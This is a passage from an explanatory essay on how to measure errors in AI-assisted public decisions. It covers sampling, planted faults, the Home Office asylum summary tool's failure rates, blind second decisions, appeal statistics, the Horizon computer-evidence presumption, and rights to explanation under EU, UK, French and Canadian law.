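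Gosciak and colleagues used planted errors in an experiment with people who do benefits work, although this was a one-off study and not an agency's routine check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists similar experiments on tasks such as nutrition decisions and law school admission questions. The fault in Allegheny County amounted to an accidental test of the same kind, involving real families.

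Officials who know they are taking part in a test may be more careful than usual. In the Colorado trial, adjudicators wrote questions without the tool, and reviewers compared these with the questions the agency had originally sent in the same cases. The reviewers preferred the trial versions 56% of the time and the originals 26%. The adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, or glad to work without a backlog, but they may also have tried harder because somebody was watching. That possibility is a good reason to hide the planted cases among ordinary ones.

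The estimate of missed faults also depends on planting faults like those the software makes. Officials catch an invented detail, such as a dog, much more easily than a missing condition, such as "on a good day". If the agency plants invented details but its software mostly drops conditions, officials will score well on the test and still sign letters like Mrs Dunn's.

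## Sampling decisions to estimate their quality

Agencies can use planted faults to test how well officials check decisions. To estimate how often the decisions themselves are wrong, an agency can draw a random sample of finished cases, in which every case has the same chance of selection, and have experienced people examine each one from the original evidence. A dip sample, a small selection of finished cases pulled for a quality check, may not be random. If a manager takes ten files from the nearest office, the results describe only that office, and perhaps only the files that were easy to find.

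Suppose the agency that refused Mrs Dunn refused 100,000 claims last year. It checks 300 of them at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰.

| True error rate | Chance that 300 random cases contain no error |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

If an agency checks 300 refusals and finds no errors, it still can't rule out an error rate of 0.5%, which would produce an error-free sample of that size more than one time in five. At 1% the chance falls to one in twenty, the threshold statisticians usually use. This gives the rule of three: after n cases without an error, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded.) For 300 cases the limit is 1%, or 1,000 wrong refusals out of 100,000. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the agency would need 3,000 cases without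 an error.

The rule assumes that the examiners recognise every error. If they catch only 60%, as the officials did in the example with planted faults, the error rate could still be about 1.7% even if they find no errors in 300 cases.

The upper limit on the error rate is much higher for small groups. If 5% of files are unusual, a sample of 300 contains about 15 of them, and even if none has an error, the error rate for unusual files could still be as high as about 18%. The agency could instead draw 150 unusual files and 150 ordinary ones, then weight the two results by the real sizes of the groups to estimate the overall error rate. If it found no errors, the upper limit for unusual files would fall to about 2%, but the limit for ordinary files would roughly double.

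None of this can show that Mrs Dunn's refusal was correct. If her case isn't in the sample, nobody has examined it. A limit of 1% allows for up to 1,000 wrongly refused people, and the sample doesn't show whether she is one of them.

### The pilot of the asylum summaries

The Home Office's asylum summary tool shows how much a sample's result depends on what happened before anyone drew it. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot in two decision-making units. In May and June 2024, 60 officials used the tool and 15 did not. In September and October the groups had 45 and 15 officials. The pilot went like this:

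1. A language model summarised the transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more.
2. Technical specialists reviewed every summary before anyone used it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary.
3. Officials in the test group used the remaining summaries.
4. Both groups logged their cases, 334 with the tool and 95 without.
5. Reviewers examined a dip sample of decisions from each group.

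Officials with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Similar proportions of decisions passed the quality review with and without summaries, and none of the reasons for failing a decision concerned the summary tool. The Home Office concluded that the tool had neither improved nor harmed decisions.

But by then the specialists had already removed the summaries most likely to do harm. The dip sample compared officials who were given summaries the specialists had checked with officials who were given none. The model's output now goes straight to the person deciding the claim, and the sample didn't measure the effect of that. The 23 minutes also excludes the time the specialists spent checking.

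The comparison was too small to settle much in any case. The evaluation doesn't give the size of the dip sample, but it can't have exceeded the 429 logged cases. Even if the reviewers had examined all of them and about three-quarters had passed, a difference of ten percentage points between the groups could have arisen by chance. If the specialists had removed nothing and every faulty summary had led to a bad decision, quality would have fallen by at most nine points, which a comparison of this size might have missed.

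The Home Office acknowledges that the pilots were small, that it chose the units because they were available and that all the methods relied on self-reporting. Of the 60 officials in the first phase, 26 answered the survey. Only 42% of them thought the summaries contained the right amount of information, although 77% found that the summaries helped them understand a case quickly. None of the officials interviewed felt that a summary had influenced their decision, but this is weak evidence because people with automation bias don't usually know they have it.

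The time saving is hard to interpret. Ministers say that officials still read every document, but Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved were minutes spent reading the transcript, so the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript. A more favourable explanation is that the summary may have spared officials a second reading rather than the first, because they often return to a case some time after the interview, and some told the evaluators that they used the summary as a refresher. The evaluation recorded how long officials took but not which pages they read, so it can't show which explanation is right.

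### The live checks of 2026

When an MP asked about error rates in April 2026, the minister repeated the pilot's 9%, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. The summary tool went into general use on 27 April. Replies to freedom of information requests show that Home Office specialists had checked 203 summaries from live use by the end of July, of which 139 passed and 45 failed. Neither Illingworth nor the press coverage of the replies explains what happened to the other 19.

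The failure rate was therefore 22%. If the specialists chose the 203 at random, the true rate is probably between 17% and 28%. If they picked difficult interviews, or summaries that somebody had complained about, 22% could be well above the rate for all summaries. Counting the missing 19 as failures would raise the rate in the sample to 32%.

A summary goes to a second review if it fails the first or if somebody flags it. Specialists reviewed 56 summaries a second time and failed 30. Only 45 had failed the first review, so at least 11 of the 56 must have been there because somebody flagged them. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that the campaigners treat the results of the two reviews as failure rates of 22% and 15%, and call both significantly higher than the pilot's 9%.

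This comparison is not straightforward because the pilot and the live checks used different tests. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or had information missing. In the live checks, according to the Home Office description quoted by Illingworth, a summary fails if the specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for consistency. One of the five criteria on the marking form is relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview. Specialists score it, but a low relevance score reportedly can't make a summary fail.

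A specialist could still fail a summary without the key facts because it is useless for orientation. But a summary can orient an official well and still omit the one condition on which the case depends. An official reading "Walks 300 metres to local shop" would learn what Mrs Dunn's claim is about, and the distance matches one in the transcript, so the summary might well pass. The live checks therefore probably undercount omissions, yet they found more failures than the pilot did. The disclosed figures don't show whether this is because the summaries got worse, the specialists became stricter about consistency, or the sample contained harder cases.

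Open Rights Group also criticises the Home Office for checking only 0.3% of summaries. This percentage is based on an estimated total of 70,000 summaries, calculated from the average number of cases the department handles each month because it hasn't disclosed how many summaries it produced. The estimated total may be too high, since the tool was in general use for only about three of the four months.

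The percentage of summaries checked hardly affects how precisely a random sample estimates the error rate. A sample of 203 is almost as precise for 70,000 summaries as for 7,000. But the low percentage does matter for the people whose summaries nobody checked. If 22% of 70,000 summaries would fail, that is over 15,000, and the checks found 45 of them. Officials can also report a bad summary to an inbox, but Illingworth reports that it received only seven messages in four months.

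The Home Office's main defence is that a bad summary needn't lead to a bad decision. Norris, the responsible minister, said in answer to a parliamentary question (*Asylum*, 2026) that officials must read all the evidence before they decide a claim, and that regular quality checks test whether they considered every document. A spokesperson repeated in October that the tools "cannot be used in isolation", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The department says it monitors the tools' performance regularly and has promised to publish updated evaluations.

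As the defence says, 22% is the rate of faulty summaries, not of wrong decisions. An official who reads the whole transcript can correct the summary. But the quality checks don't examine the summaries, so they can't show how often officials make such corrections. To find out, the department could trace its 45 failed summaries to the decisions that followed and see whether each mistake appeared in the reasons for the decision.

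Even less is known about the Home Office's other tool, the chat program for searching country policy, because there is no sample from which to estimate its error rate. In April the minister told Parliament that specialists were still testing it. By August his successor had confirmed that the testing had stopped.

Bot Mutiny reports that the borders inspector is considering an inspection of the tools. The year before, the inspectorate found that the effectiveness and reliability of one of them "were varied".

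### A second decision by someone who hasn't seen the first

The specialists who did the second review did not fail 26 of the 56 summaries. Perhaps the first reviewers had been too strict, or the marking form leaves room for judgement. Summaries that pass without a flag are not reviewed again, so the process can correct the result for a summary that was wrongly failed, but is much less likely to catch one that was wrongly passed.

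A blind second decision avoids this problem. The agency draws finished claims at random, whatever the outcome, and gives the evidence for each one to another official who doesn't know what the first one decided. Suppose two officials each decide the same 100 claims.

| | Second official grants | Second official refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official grants | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First official refuses | 10 | 70 | 80 |
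| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 80 claims, which sounds reassuring. But each refuses 80% of claims, so they would often agree even if they decided at random. Both would refuse 0.8 × 0.8, or 64% of the time, and both would grant 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. Chance alone would produce 68% agreement. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure, is the share of the remaining distance that the officials cover. With observed agreement pₒ and chance agreement pₑ:

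κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ) = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

Kappa is 1 if officials always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would predict. For the officials here, it is little more than a third.

Kappa can differ between pairs of officials who agree equally often, because it also depends on the share of claims they grant. If each official granted half the claims and they again agreed on 80 out of 100, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.60. The officials disagree about 20 claims in both examples, but kappa makes the second pair look far more consistent. This makes it a poor way to compare a benefit that an agency usually refuses with one that it refuses half the time. Publishing the whole table of both officials' decisions is better, and also shows whether one official is harsher than the other.

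Two officials who read only the summary of Mrs Dunn's interview will probably both refuse her for the same bad reason. The second official should therefore work from the transcript and the other original documents, without seeing the summary, the risk score or the draft letter.

With that precaution, an agency can use second decisions to measure how a tool changes decisions, even when nobody knows the right answers. The agency randomly assigns claims to officials with or without the unfiltered summaries, then has a second official decide each claim again from the full record. Suppose the second official disagrees with 20% of the decisions made without summaries and 26% of those made with them. The 20% is the ordinary disagreement between two careful people. The extra six percentage points are an effect of the summaries, unless chance produced them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real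 difference of that size, the agency would need nearly 800 claims in each group. The total would be more than three times the number that officials logged in the Home Office pilot.

For a single claimant, a second decision gives only limited evidence. If another official would have granted Mrs Dunn's claim, her case may be one on which reasonable people differ, or the first official may have missed something. The agency has to compare the two sets of reasons to find out which. If the two officials agree, a careless mistake is less likely, but both may have relied on a record that leaves out her bad days because nobody asked about them.

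### How often officials are wrong without the summaries

The 22% failure rate for summaries can be compared with the quality of officials' own work, which in asylum cases was poor before the summary tool arrived. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, reports that the Home Office wanted at least 75% of decisions to get one of the top two quality scores, but the main decision-making units had missed their quality targets for over two years. He blames, among other things, a management focus on productivity, rushed recruitment and shortened training.

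In August and September 2025, the Home Office's own Chief Casework Team drew a sample of 47 from 348 decisions to grant asylum. According to the inspector's report, as quoted by EIN, 37 of the 47 (79%) had insufficient evidence for a decision and were "therefore likely to be incorrect". If the team chose the sample at random, the true share among the 348 is probably between two-thirds and nearly nine-tenths. The inspector warns that this was one limited exercise, but says that if it were typical, the quality of decisions was "not in a good state".

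The finding does not show that these grants were probably wrong. An official who grants asylum on too little evidence has decided badly, but the person may still be a refugee, and a longer interview might have established it. The sample also contained no refusals, so it can't show how often officials wrongly refuse asylum, the mistake that refused applicants care about.

The department's routine checks give very different results. *A quick one from me on the stats*, a post on the newsletter Thoughts on Immigration, explains that reviewers score decisions from QS1 to QS5 and count only QS5 as incorrect. It reports that only 6% of the decisions checked in each of the past two years scored QS5. Decisions scored QS3 or QS4 go back to the official for correction but still count as correct. Both of the department's measures come from the same kind of review but use different cut-offs, so it can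 miss its target of 75% in the top two categories and still report that only 6% of decisions are probably wrong.

The error rate for refusals of American food aid is similarly ambiguous. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly half of refusals in 2023 were improper or came without adequate notice to the applicant. A refusal without adequate notice is faulty, but the family may not have been entitled to aid.

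The Home Office can't defend its tool by pointing out that 79% is worse than 22%, because one figure describes evidence for grants and the other summaries. A fair comparison would apply the same test to decisions made with and without the tool. Still, the poor baseline counts against opponents' common argument that removing these tools would return asylum seekers to careful human decisions.

It is also unclear whether the summaries have sped up the system. Open Rights Group's analysis, as the Electronic Immigration Network describes it, found that officials made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025. The average time between interview and decision rose by 29%. Changes in staffing or the mix of cases could explain both figures, so they aren't evidence that the tool slowed officials down, but saving 23 minutes per transcript hasn't visibly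 shortened the wait.

### What appeal rates measure

Unlike the internal checks, appeals seem to offer an independent judge who looks at the whole case. The tribunal decided 49% of the asylum appeals that ended between July and September 2025, and 39% of those it decided succeeded. *A quick one from me on the stats* compares this with the department's internal figure of 6%, which it calls unrealistically generous.

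The two figures could in principle both be right. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 60 of 1,000 applicants. If the tribunal decides only 150 appeals and nearly all 60 are among them, about 39% of those appeals will succeed. But that requires appeals to be rare and almost every wrongly refused person to pursue one to the end. Appeals seem unlikely to be rare among people who face removal from the country, and it would be surprising for almost everyone wrongly refused any benefit or permit to pursue an appeal to the end. The high success rate is therefore a good reason to distrust the 6%, although it doesn't provide a better estimate.

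The success rate of appeals isn't a reliable estimate of how often officials wrongly refuse claims, because the appeals that reach a judge aren't a random sample of refusals. If people with strong claims are more likely to appeal, the success rate overstates how often officials are wrong. A judge may also have medical reports or other documents that didn't exist when the official decided, so a successful appeal doesn't prove that the official misjudged the evidence in the file.

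The Home Office also affects which cases the tribunal sees. ICIBI's *Call for Evidence*, a notice from the borders inspectorate, explains that the department reviews decisions under appeal before they go to the tribunal. Suppose 400 people appeal and 160 of them would win, a success rate of 40%. If the department finds 80 of those 160 in its review and withdraws the refusals, the tribunal hears 320 appeals and allows 80, a success rate of 25%. The review helps those 80 people, but anyone who judged first decisions by the tribunal's rate would wrongly conclude that those decisions had improved.

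Appeals also don't expose wrongful grants, because people who are granted asylum don't appeal against the grant. None of the 37 doubtful grants in the Chief Casework Team's sample would appear in the tribunal's statistics.

Appeals are better for discovering kinds of error than for estimating how common they are. A fault that affects one letter in 1,000 has only about a 26% chance of appearing in a random sample of 300, but the person who receives the faulty letter has a strong reason to look for the fault. The Moroccan woman's challenge, for example, led a judge to look for the policy note in her refusal. An agency that learns of such a fault on appeal can search its other letters for it.

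### Why review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals didn't help

Reversal rates are much more useful when the cases that get a treatment are chosen at random. Daniel Ho and three co-authors studied an example of this in earlier work on the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on disputes about benefits for former members of the armed forces. From 2003 to 2016 the Board randomly selected 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions for quality review. A team of full-time lawyers read these drafts and, if they found a legal error, wrote a memo to the judge, who could correct the draft before issuing it.

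Because the drafts were selected at random, veterans with strong cases or good lawyers were about equally common in the selected and unselected groups, and whatever influenced who appealed affected both groups alike. Ho and his co-authors could therefore compare how the two groups fared in court, using records of nearly 600,000 cases. If the reviewing lawyers had been catching errors that mattered, fewer of the reviewed decisions should have led to appeals and reversals. The comparison showed no appreciable difference, and the large number of cases made the estimate precise.

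The Board's internal records suggested that this happened because the review had two conflicting purposes. It was supposed to correct errors, but it also produced the accuracy rate by which the Board measured its own performance. Every error the lawyers recorded lowered that rate, so a team that applied the court's strict standard would have prevented more reversals but made the Board look worse.

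An agency can reduce this conflict by giving the two jobs to different people, or by having outsiders calculate the published rate. The same risk exists wherever managers have a target for quality scores. Home Office units have missed their target for years, so managers there can't simply have been adjusting scores to meet it. But because QS3 and QS4 count as correct, the reported error rate is lower than the share of decisions returned.

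The result in the veterans' cases shows that one well-staffed programme, with lawyers who had time to read the drafts, went on for over a decade without achieving what the Board had set it up to do, though it doesn't show that review is useless. The Board could have discovered the failure much earlier by making the same comparison itself.

### Measuring a tool before relying on it

Ho and colleagues argue in their later work that agencies have a legal duty to make such measurements. American courts decide how much procedure fairness requires partly by considering the risk that the government will wrongly take something from a person. That risk is a rate, and nobody can know it for a new tool without testing it. They argue that lawsuits by a few claimants can't establish this rate, because an automated system can decide far more cases than courts will ever examine.

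Unemployment agencies had strong reasons to automate. During the pandemic, some American states received up to 33 times as many claims as normal. One state estimated that it needed at least three times its usual staff, but its workforce grew by only 42%. Another state claimed that its system had "taught itself" all the eligibility rules and had cleared a huge backlog within a month. Checking a random sample of a few hundred of the system's decisions would have shown whether they were any good.

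Ho and colleagues also audited the chatbots that state unemployment agencies offer to claimants, testing their capabilities, accuracy and vulnerabilities. The audit found weaknesses in these tools, which had barely been evaluated. They mention New York City's chatbot as a warning from another field. It wrongly told landlords they could reject tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a form of government rent assistance.

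People who get a wrong answer from an agency's chatbot may never apply, so there is no decision to sample, as with Pennsylvania's eligibility website. The agency has to test the advice directly, by asking the chatbot questions whose answers the agency already knows.

Ho and colleagues see no practical reason why the states couldn't evaluate their chatbots, though an agency might reply that it lacks the money and staff. They point to the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service, which is large, short of resources and under constant pressure to answer more calls. It evaluated its telephone helpline, which gives the same kind of service that the chatbots are supposed to provide, and kept doing so as it added machine assistance for its staff.

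## Legal review and the burden of proving an error

A random sample can show an agency roughly how many of its refusals are wrong, but Mrs Dunn needs a tribunal or a court to overturn hers. A tribunal hearing an appeal on the merits decides her claim again, while a court conducting judicial review considers only whether the agency decided it lawfully and fairly.

In a British benefit appeal, the tribunal can question the claimant, look at new evidence and replace the agency's decision with its own. It considers the claimant's circumstances at the time of the original decision. If Mrs Dunn's arthritis got worse afterwards, that wouldn't count, but her sister's account of how she was walking that month would. The tribunal could also ask Mrs Dunn how far she can walk on most days. Although it still couldn't measure the distance and might misjudge which account was more likely, it would no longer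 depend on the summary.

Some official decisions carry no right to such an appeal, and judicial review may then be the only way to challenge them in court. In *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, Sales (2024), a UK Supreme Court judge, describes how it works in England. The court considers whether the procedure was unfair, and whether the decision was outside the official's legal powers or the range of reasonable responses. Witnesses don't normally give evidence, and the agency doesn't normally have to hand over its documents, but it has a duty of candour to explain all the relevant facts fully to the court. An agency that bought its model from a supplier and never examined it may be able to tell the court little about how it works.

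### Reviewing a decision without knowing the right answer

Canada's leading case on judicial review, *Vavilov* (2019), concerned citizenship, not software. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false names. Canadian law denies citizenship by birth to the children of foreign diplomats and certain other employees of foreign governments, and an official cancelled his citizenship because his parents had worked for Russia. The Supreme Court of Canada found this unreasonable because the official had not addressed strong legal grounds for thinking that the exception covers only people with diplomatic immunity, which the spies did not have.

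The court's test of reasonableness works roughly like this:

1. The court starts from the reasons the official gave and reads them together with the case record.
2. It checks whether the reasoning holds together, without contradictions or missing steps.
3. It checks whether the decision is defensible given the law, the evidence and what the person argued.
4. The person challenging the decision has to show a serious flaw, not a minor slip.
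5. If she succeeds, the court usually sends the case back for a new decision.

A judge could apply all five steps to Mrs Dunn's refusal without knowing how far she walks. The reasoning in the letter is missing a step, because it goes straight from what she can do on a good day to what she can do on most days. The same test explains why the *Horvath* case, which involved a nonexistent quotation, went back to the tribunal although nobody had established whether the man deserved refugee status.

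*Vavilov* also requires the official's own reasons to justify the decision, even if other reasons could have justified the same outcome. If Mrs Dunn's file contained a physiotherapist's report that the official never mentioned, the agency's lawyers could not normally defend the refusal in court by using the report to make a better argument.

This kind of review can uphold a wrong decision because the decision was reasonable. It also relies on the written reasons to show how the official reached the decision, but a language model can write a coherent letter for an official who never thought the case through. The more fluent the letter, the harder it is to find a gap in the reasoning. Courts therefore need to know who or what wrote the reasons, and when.

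Sales notes that English courts are reluctant to let an agency replace its original reasons with later ones, because even an honest official may shape the new reasons to fit the challenge. He thinks the same caution should apply to software, especially when the responsible official can't explain the output. He would accept software as an aid if the official can show that she exercised real oversight, had the authority and competence to change the result, and considered all the relevant data. On that approach, a signature on Mrs Dunn's letter would not be enough.

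### Who has to prove the fault

In judicial review, the claimant has to show that the decision was unlawful. Benefit appeals place less of the burden on the claimant. In *Kerr v Department for Social Development* (2004), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, treated a benefit claim as a joint inquiry in which the department is responsible for asking the right questions. The burden of proof matters only if facts are still unknown after that inquiry. The claimant then loses if the missing fact is a condition of the benefit, and the department loses if it is an exception.

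Mrs Dunn qualifies for her benefit only if, on most days, she cannot walk 200 metres, so she would lose if the tribunal could make no finding about this. But her own account is evidence, and the agency can hardly rely on a gap that its interviewer left. If the agency were claiming money back from her, it would have to prove the debt. Robodebt in effect reversed this burden by leaving people to find old payslips.

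An error is hardest to prove when the public body holds the evidence. Sales suggests that if the body can't explain how its system works, courts may have to presume that the decision was unlawful and order a human official to decide again. English criminal law does nearly the opposite, presuming that a computer worked correctly unless there is evidence that it didn't.

### The computer presumption in the Horizon cases

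Before 2000, anyone using a computer document as evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. Parliament repealed this rule on the advice of the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts now presume a computer was working correctly unless the defendant can show that it may not have been. The party relying on the evidence then has to prove that it was.

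The Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, showed what this can mean in practice. The people who ran local branches, called sub-postmasters, entered their transactions, and Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should hold. A prosecution could go like this:

1. Horizon shows that a branch should have £20,000 more than it does.
2. The prosecution presents the £20,000 as missing money. Unless somebody raises a real doubt about Horizon, it doesn't have to prove that the system works.
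3. The sub-postmaster says she took nothing and that the computer must be wrong.
4. To support this, she needs error logs and fault reports, which are with the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu.
5. All she can show the jury is an unexplained shortfall, and it would look the same if she had stolen the money.

Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* reports that Paul Marshall, a barrister who represented some of the sub-postmasters, describes the last difficulty in similar terms. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon data. Judges later overturned some of the convictions, and an Act of Parliament quashed most of the others in May 2024.

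The presumption was not the only cause of the wrongful convictions. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it found that the Post Office had failed to investigate or disclose problems with Horizon, had treated a shortfall in an unreliable system as a definite loss, and had in effect required the defendants to prove that there was no loss. Boing Boing's *Courts in UK may stop treating computer data as legally infallible* (2024) claims that apparently nobody invoked the presumption in these cases, though it still affected them. If so, an enforced duty to hand over the error logs would have helped more than abolishing the presumption.

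Proving a fault also gets harder with time. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture. Lord Beamish, who campaigns for the sub-postmasters, told Parliament that the Post Office at first said it had no information about Capture. In 2026 the Post Office opposed appeals against convictions from before Horizon. Flinders reports in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that the Post Office's chairman argued that it is unclear how far the convictions relied on Capture and that there seems to be other evidence. An official advisory board on compensation replied that the argument was neither balanced nor persuasive.

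### Reform in 2026

The government asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025 but had not changed it by the following spring. In the House of Lords, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to abolish it. A court could then admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment on 10 March 2026, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. Lord Arbuthnot, who supported her, understood that the minister wanted to deal with the problem through court rules instead, and complained that this would leave the presumption in place.

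The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved a draft on 1 May for ministers to discuss with the peers involved, according to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026). The draft is meant to make parties comply with existing conditions. Under one of these, if a computer's output depends on information that a person supplied, such as an entry that a clerk may have mistyped, whoever relies on the output has to prove that the information was accurate. The draft belongs in the hearsay part of the rules, and *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October, leaves that part unchanged.

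The main argument for keeping some presumption is practical. Computer evidence appears in a large share of prosecutions, and the old rule could cover text messages and email chains as well as accounting software if Parliament restored it. The Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reports the Ministry's warning that proving every device was working could slow cases down. The committee discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring such proof in every case. Most of the effort would go into evidence that nobody doubts, and a guilty defendant could use the requirement to cause delay.

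The main argument against the presumption is that it puts the burden of proving an error on whoever knows least about the system. Computer Weekly's article points out that courts are assuming something suppliers won't guarantee, since software contracts commonly exclude any promise that a program is free of errors. According to a letter from the minister that Arbuthnot cited, France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory procedure for authentication. Arbuthnot added that criminal courts in those countries had continued to function.

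These arguments are compatible. Courts could keep accepting undisputed computer evidence, but require a public body to produce its error logs and test results as soon as someone gives a specific reason to doubt its software. Baroness Kidron asked how a person affected by a glitch could argue her case "without having proper access to the system". This duty would address her concern and add no burden in undisputed cases.

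It would still leave out many of the faults that matter in benefit cases. The presumption is that the computer was working properly, and in that sense Robodebt's software was, because it averaged people's incomes as its designers intended. The model that left "on a good day" out of Mrs Dunn's summary was also working properly in that sense. To prove faults like these, the person needs to know what the software did with her information. Lawyers also disagree about how far the presumption applies outside criminal cases.

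### What a person can ask for

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency said it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The EU Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could get no explanation of her score, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her.

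In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't understand it. The company might instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If it claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

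Mrs Dunn would learn from that how much her variable condition raised her score, but not whether the model should have counted it. She would also first have to show that the official relied heavily on the score, and her file doesn't reveal this.

The EU's AI Act avoids that difficulty. If a public body bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, the person affected can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if an official made it. The right starts on 2 August 2026 and is in a different chapter from the high-risk duties that the July 2026 amendment postponed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them appear to have been postponed too. A benefits agency could therefore argue that it doesn't have to explain anything until December 2027.

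The two EU rulings don't bind British courts, and British law has moved the other way. Britain's data protection law used to ban fully automated decisions with serious effects, with a few exceptions. Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, it generally allows them with safeguards. The agency must tell the person about the decision, let her comment on and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, and these limits would cover Mrs Dunn's claim. But a decision counts as fully automated only if no human was meaningfully involved, and the agency would point to the official who signed her letter.

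According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, British benefit claimants also have a right to a written explanation of any decision they can appeal against. The most useful right for Mrs Dunn may be an older one. In both the EU and Britain, people can, with some exceptions, ask for a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds about them, whether or not it used software to make a decision.

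| Right | When it applies | What Mrs Dunn could check with it |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, after the two rulings | The official relied heavily on the score | Which facts raised her score, and whether they are true |
| EU AI Act | A high-risk system contributed to the decision | What part the score or the summary played |
| British rules on automated decisions | No person was meaningfully involved | Little directly, but an official would have to look again |
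| British benefits law | She can appeal against the decision | Whether the stated reason fits the legal test |
| Access to personal data, EU and Britain | The agency holds data about her | Whether the summary matches the transcript |

Only the last of these would be likely to lead her directly to the missing words on page seven.

### Two stricter approaches

France limits the kind of software that can decide alone. In June 2018 its Constitutional Council approved a law that allows fully automated administrative decisions if the decision mentions the algorithm, the person can ask for a review that doesn't rely on it alone, and the software doesn't use sensitive data. An agency also can't base a decision solely on an algorithm if disclosing how it works would reveal a protected secret. The Council added that agencies may not rely solely on software that can revise its own rules without their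 control and approval. They must understand the software well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in plain terms, how it handled her case.

The scope of the French limit is debatable. A risk model that an agency trains once, tests and then freezes doesn't revise its own rules, so the ban on self-revising software may not cover it. But the duty to explain might still exclude it, since a list of weights doesn't explain a case intelligibly. The limit also applies only when the software is the sole basis for the decision, so an agency could avoid it by having an official approve whatever the software produces.

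Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, covers software that helps officials decide as well as software that decides alone. Before using a system, a federal agency must assess it and assign it one of four levels, based on how serious and lasting its effects could be. Software may decide alone at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two. Agencies must also test their data and systems, tell people that they use automation, and offer a way to challenge the result. Systems with more serious effects also require outside review and fuller explanations of refusals.

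Under the Canadian approach, the harm a decision can do matters more than the type of software. This seems the better starting point, because a simple rule can wrongly cut off someone's income just as a learning model can. But enforcement is weak, because the Directive is government policy, not an Act of Parliament, and breaking it doesn't automatically make a decision invalid. The Directive also relies on human decision-makers for the most serious cases. Kémy Adé's refusal letter said that an officer had reviewed her file, yet it wrongly said she had a job assembling control circuits.

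### The opinion on the Home Office tools

No British court has set out what officials must disclose about a language model's summary. The fullest argument so far is an 84-page legal opinion by the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. Open Rights Group, which campaigns against these tools, commissioned the opinion and published it in March 2026. It is advice to one side in a dispute, not a ruling.

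According to EIN, the barristers argue that asylum applicants have a common law right to know whether and how officials use AI on their claims, and to receive the summaries. They consider the current practice of not telling applicants "likely to be unlawful". Their argument is strongest for interview summaries, because the applicant knows what she said and could correct the text. They also argue that the Home Office may have a legal duty to investigate the tools' accuracy and their effect on decisions before relying on them, and to consider whether it could save the same time without AI. They add that without a published equality assessment, the department can't show that it has examined whether the tools disadvantage some groups.

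The Home Office generally defends the tools by saying that trained specialists make the decisions and must read all the evidence. If they do, this largely answers the concern that they will overlook something the summary left out. It doesn't answer the argument for disclosing the summary to the applicant, because an official who reads the whole transcript can still miss an error that she would have noticed. Sending her the half-page summary would take very little effort.

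## Standards for judging a decision whose right answer is unknown

Reasonableness review is one of several ways to judge the decision to refuse Mrs Dunn without knowing how far she walks. A standard of evaluation is a stated test for judging whether a decision is good or bad. The following five standards don't require the right answer, but each requires something else.

| Standard | A decision meets it if | What the assessor needs |
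|---|---|---|
| Procedure | the agency took every step the law requires | A record of the steps |
| Reasons | the stated grounds are true, have a source and are enough for the result | The letter, the case record and the legal test |
| Validity | the method works for this kind of case, and the agency applied it properly here | Tests on similar cases, and notes of what happened in this one |
| Agreement | competent people deciding independently would reach the same result | Several deciders and the original evidence |
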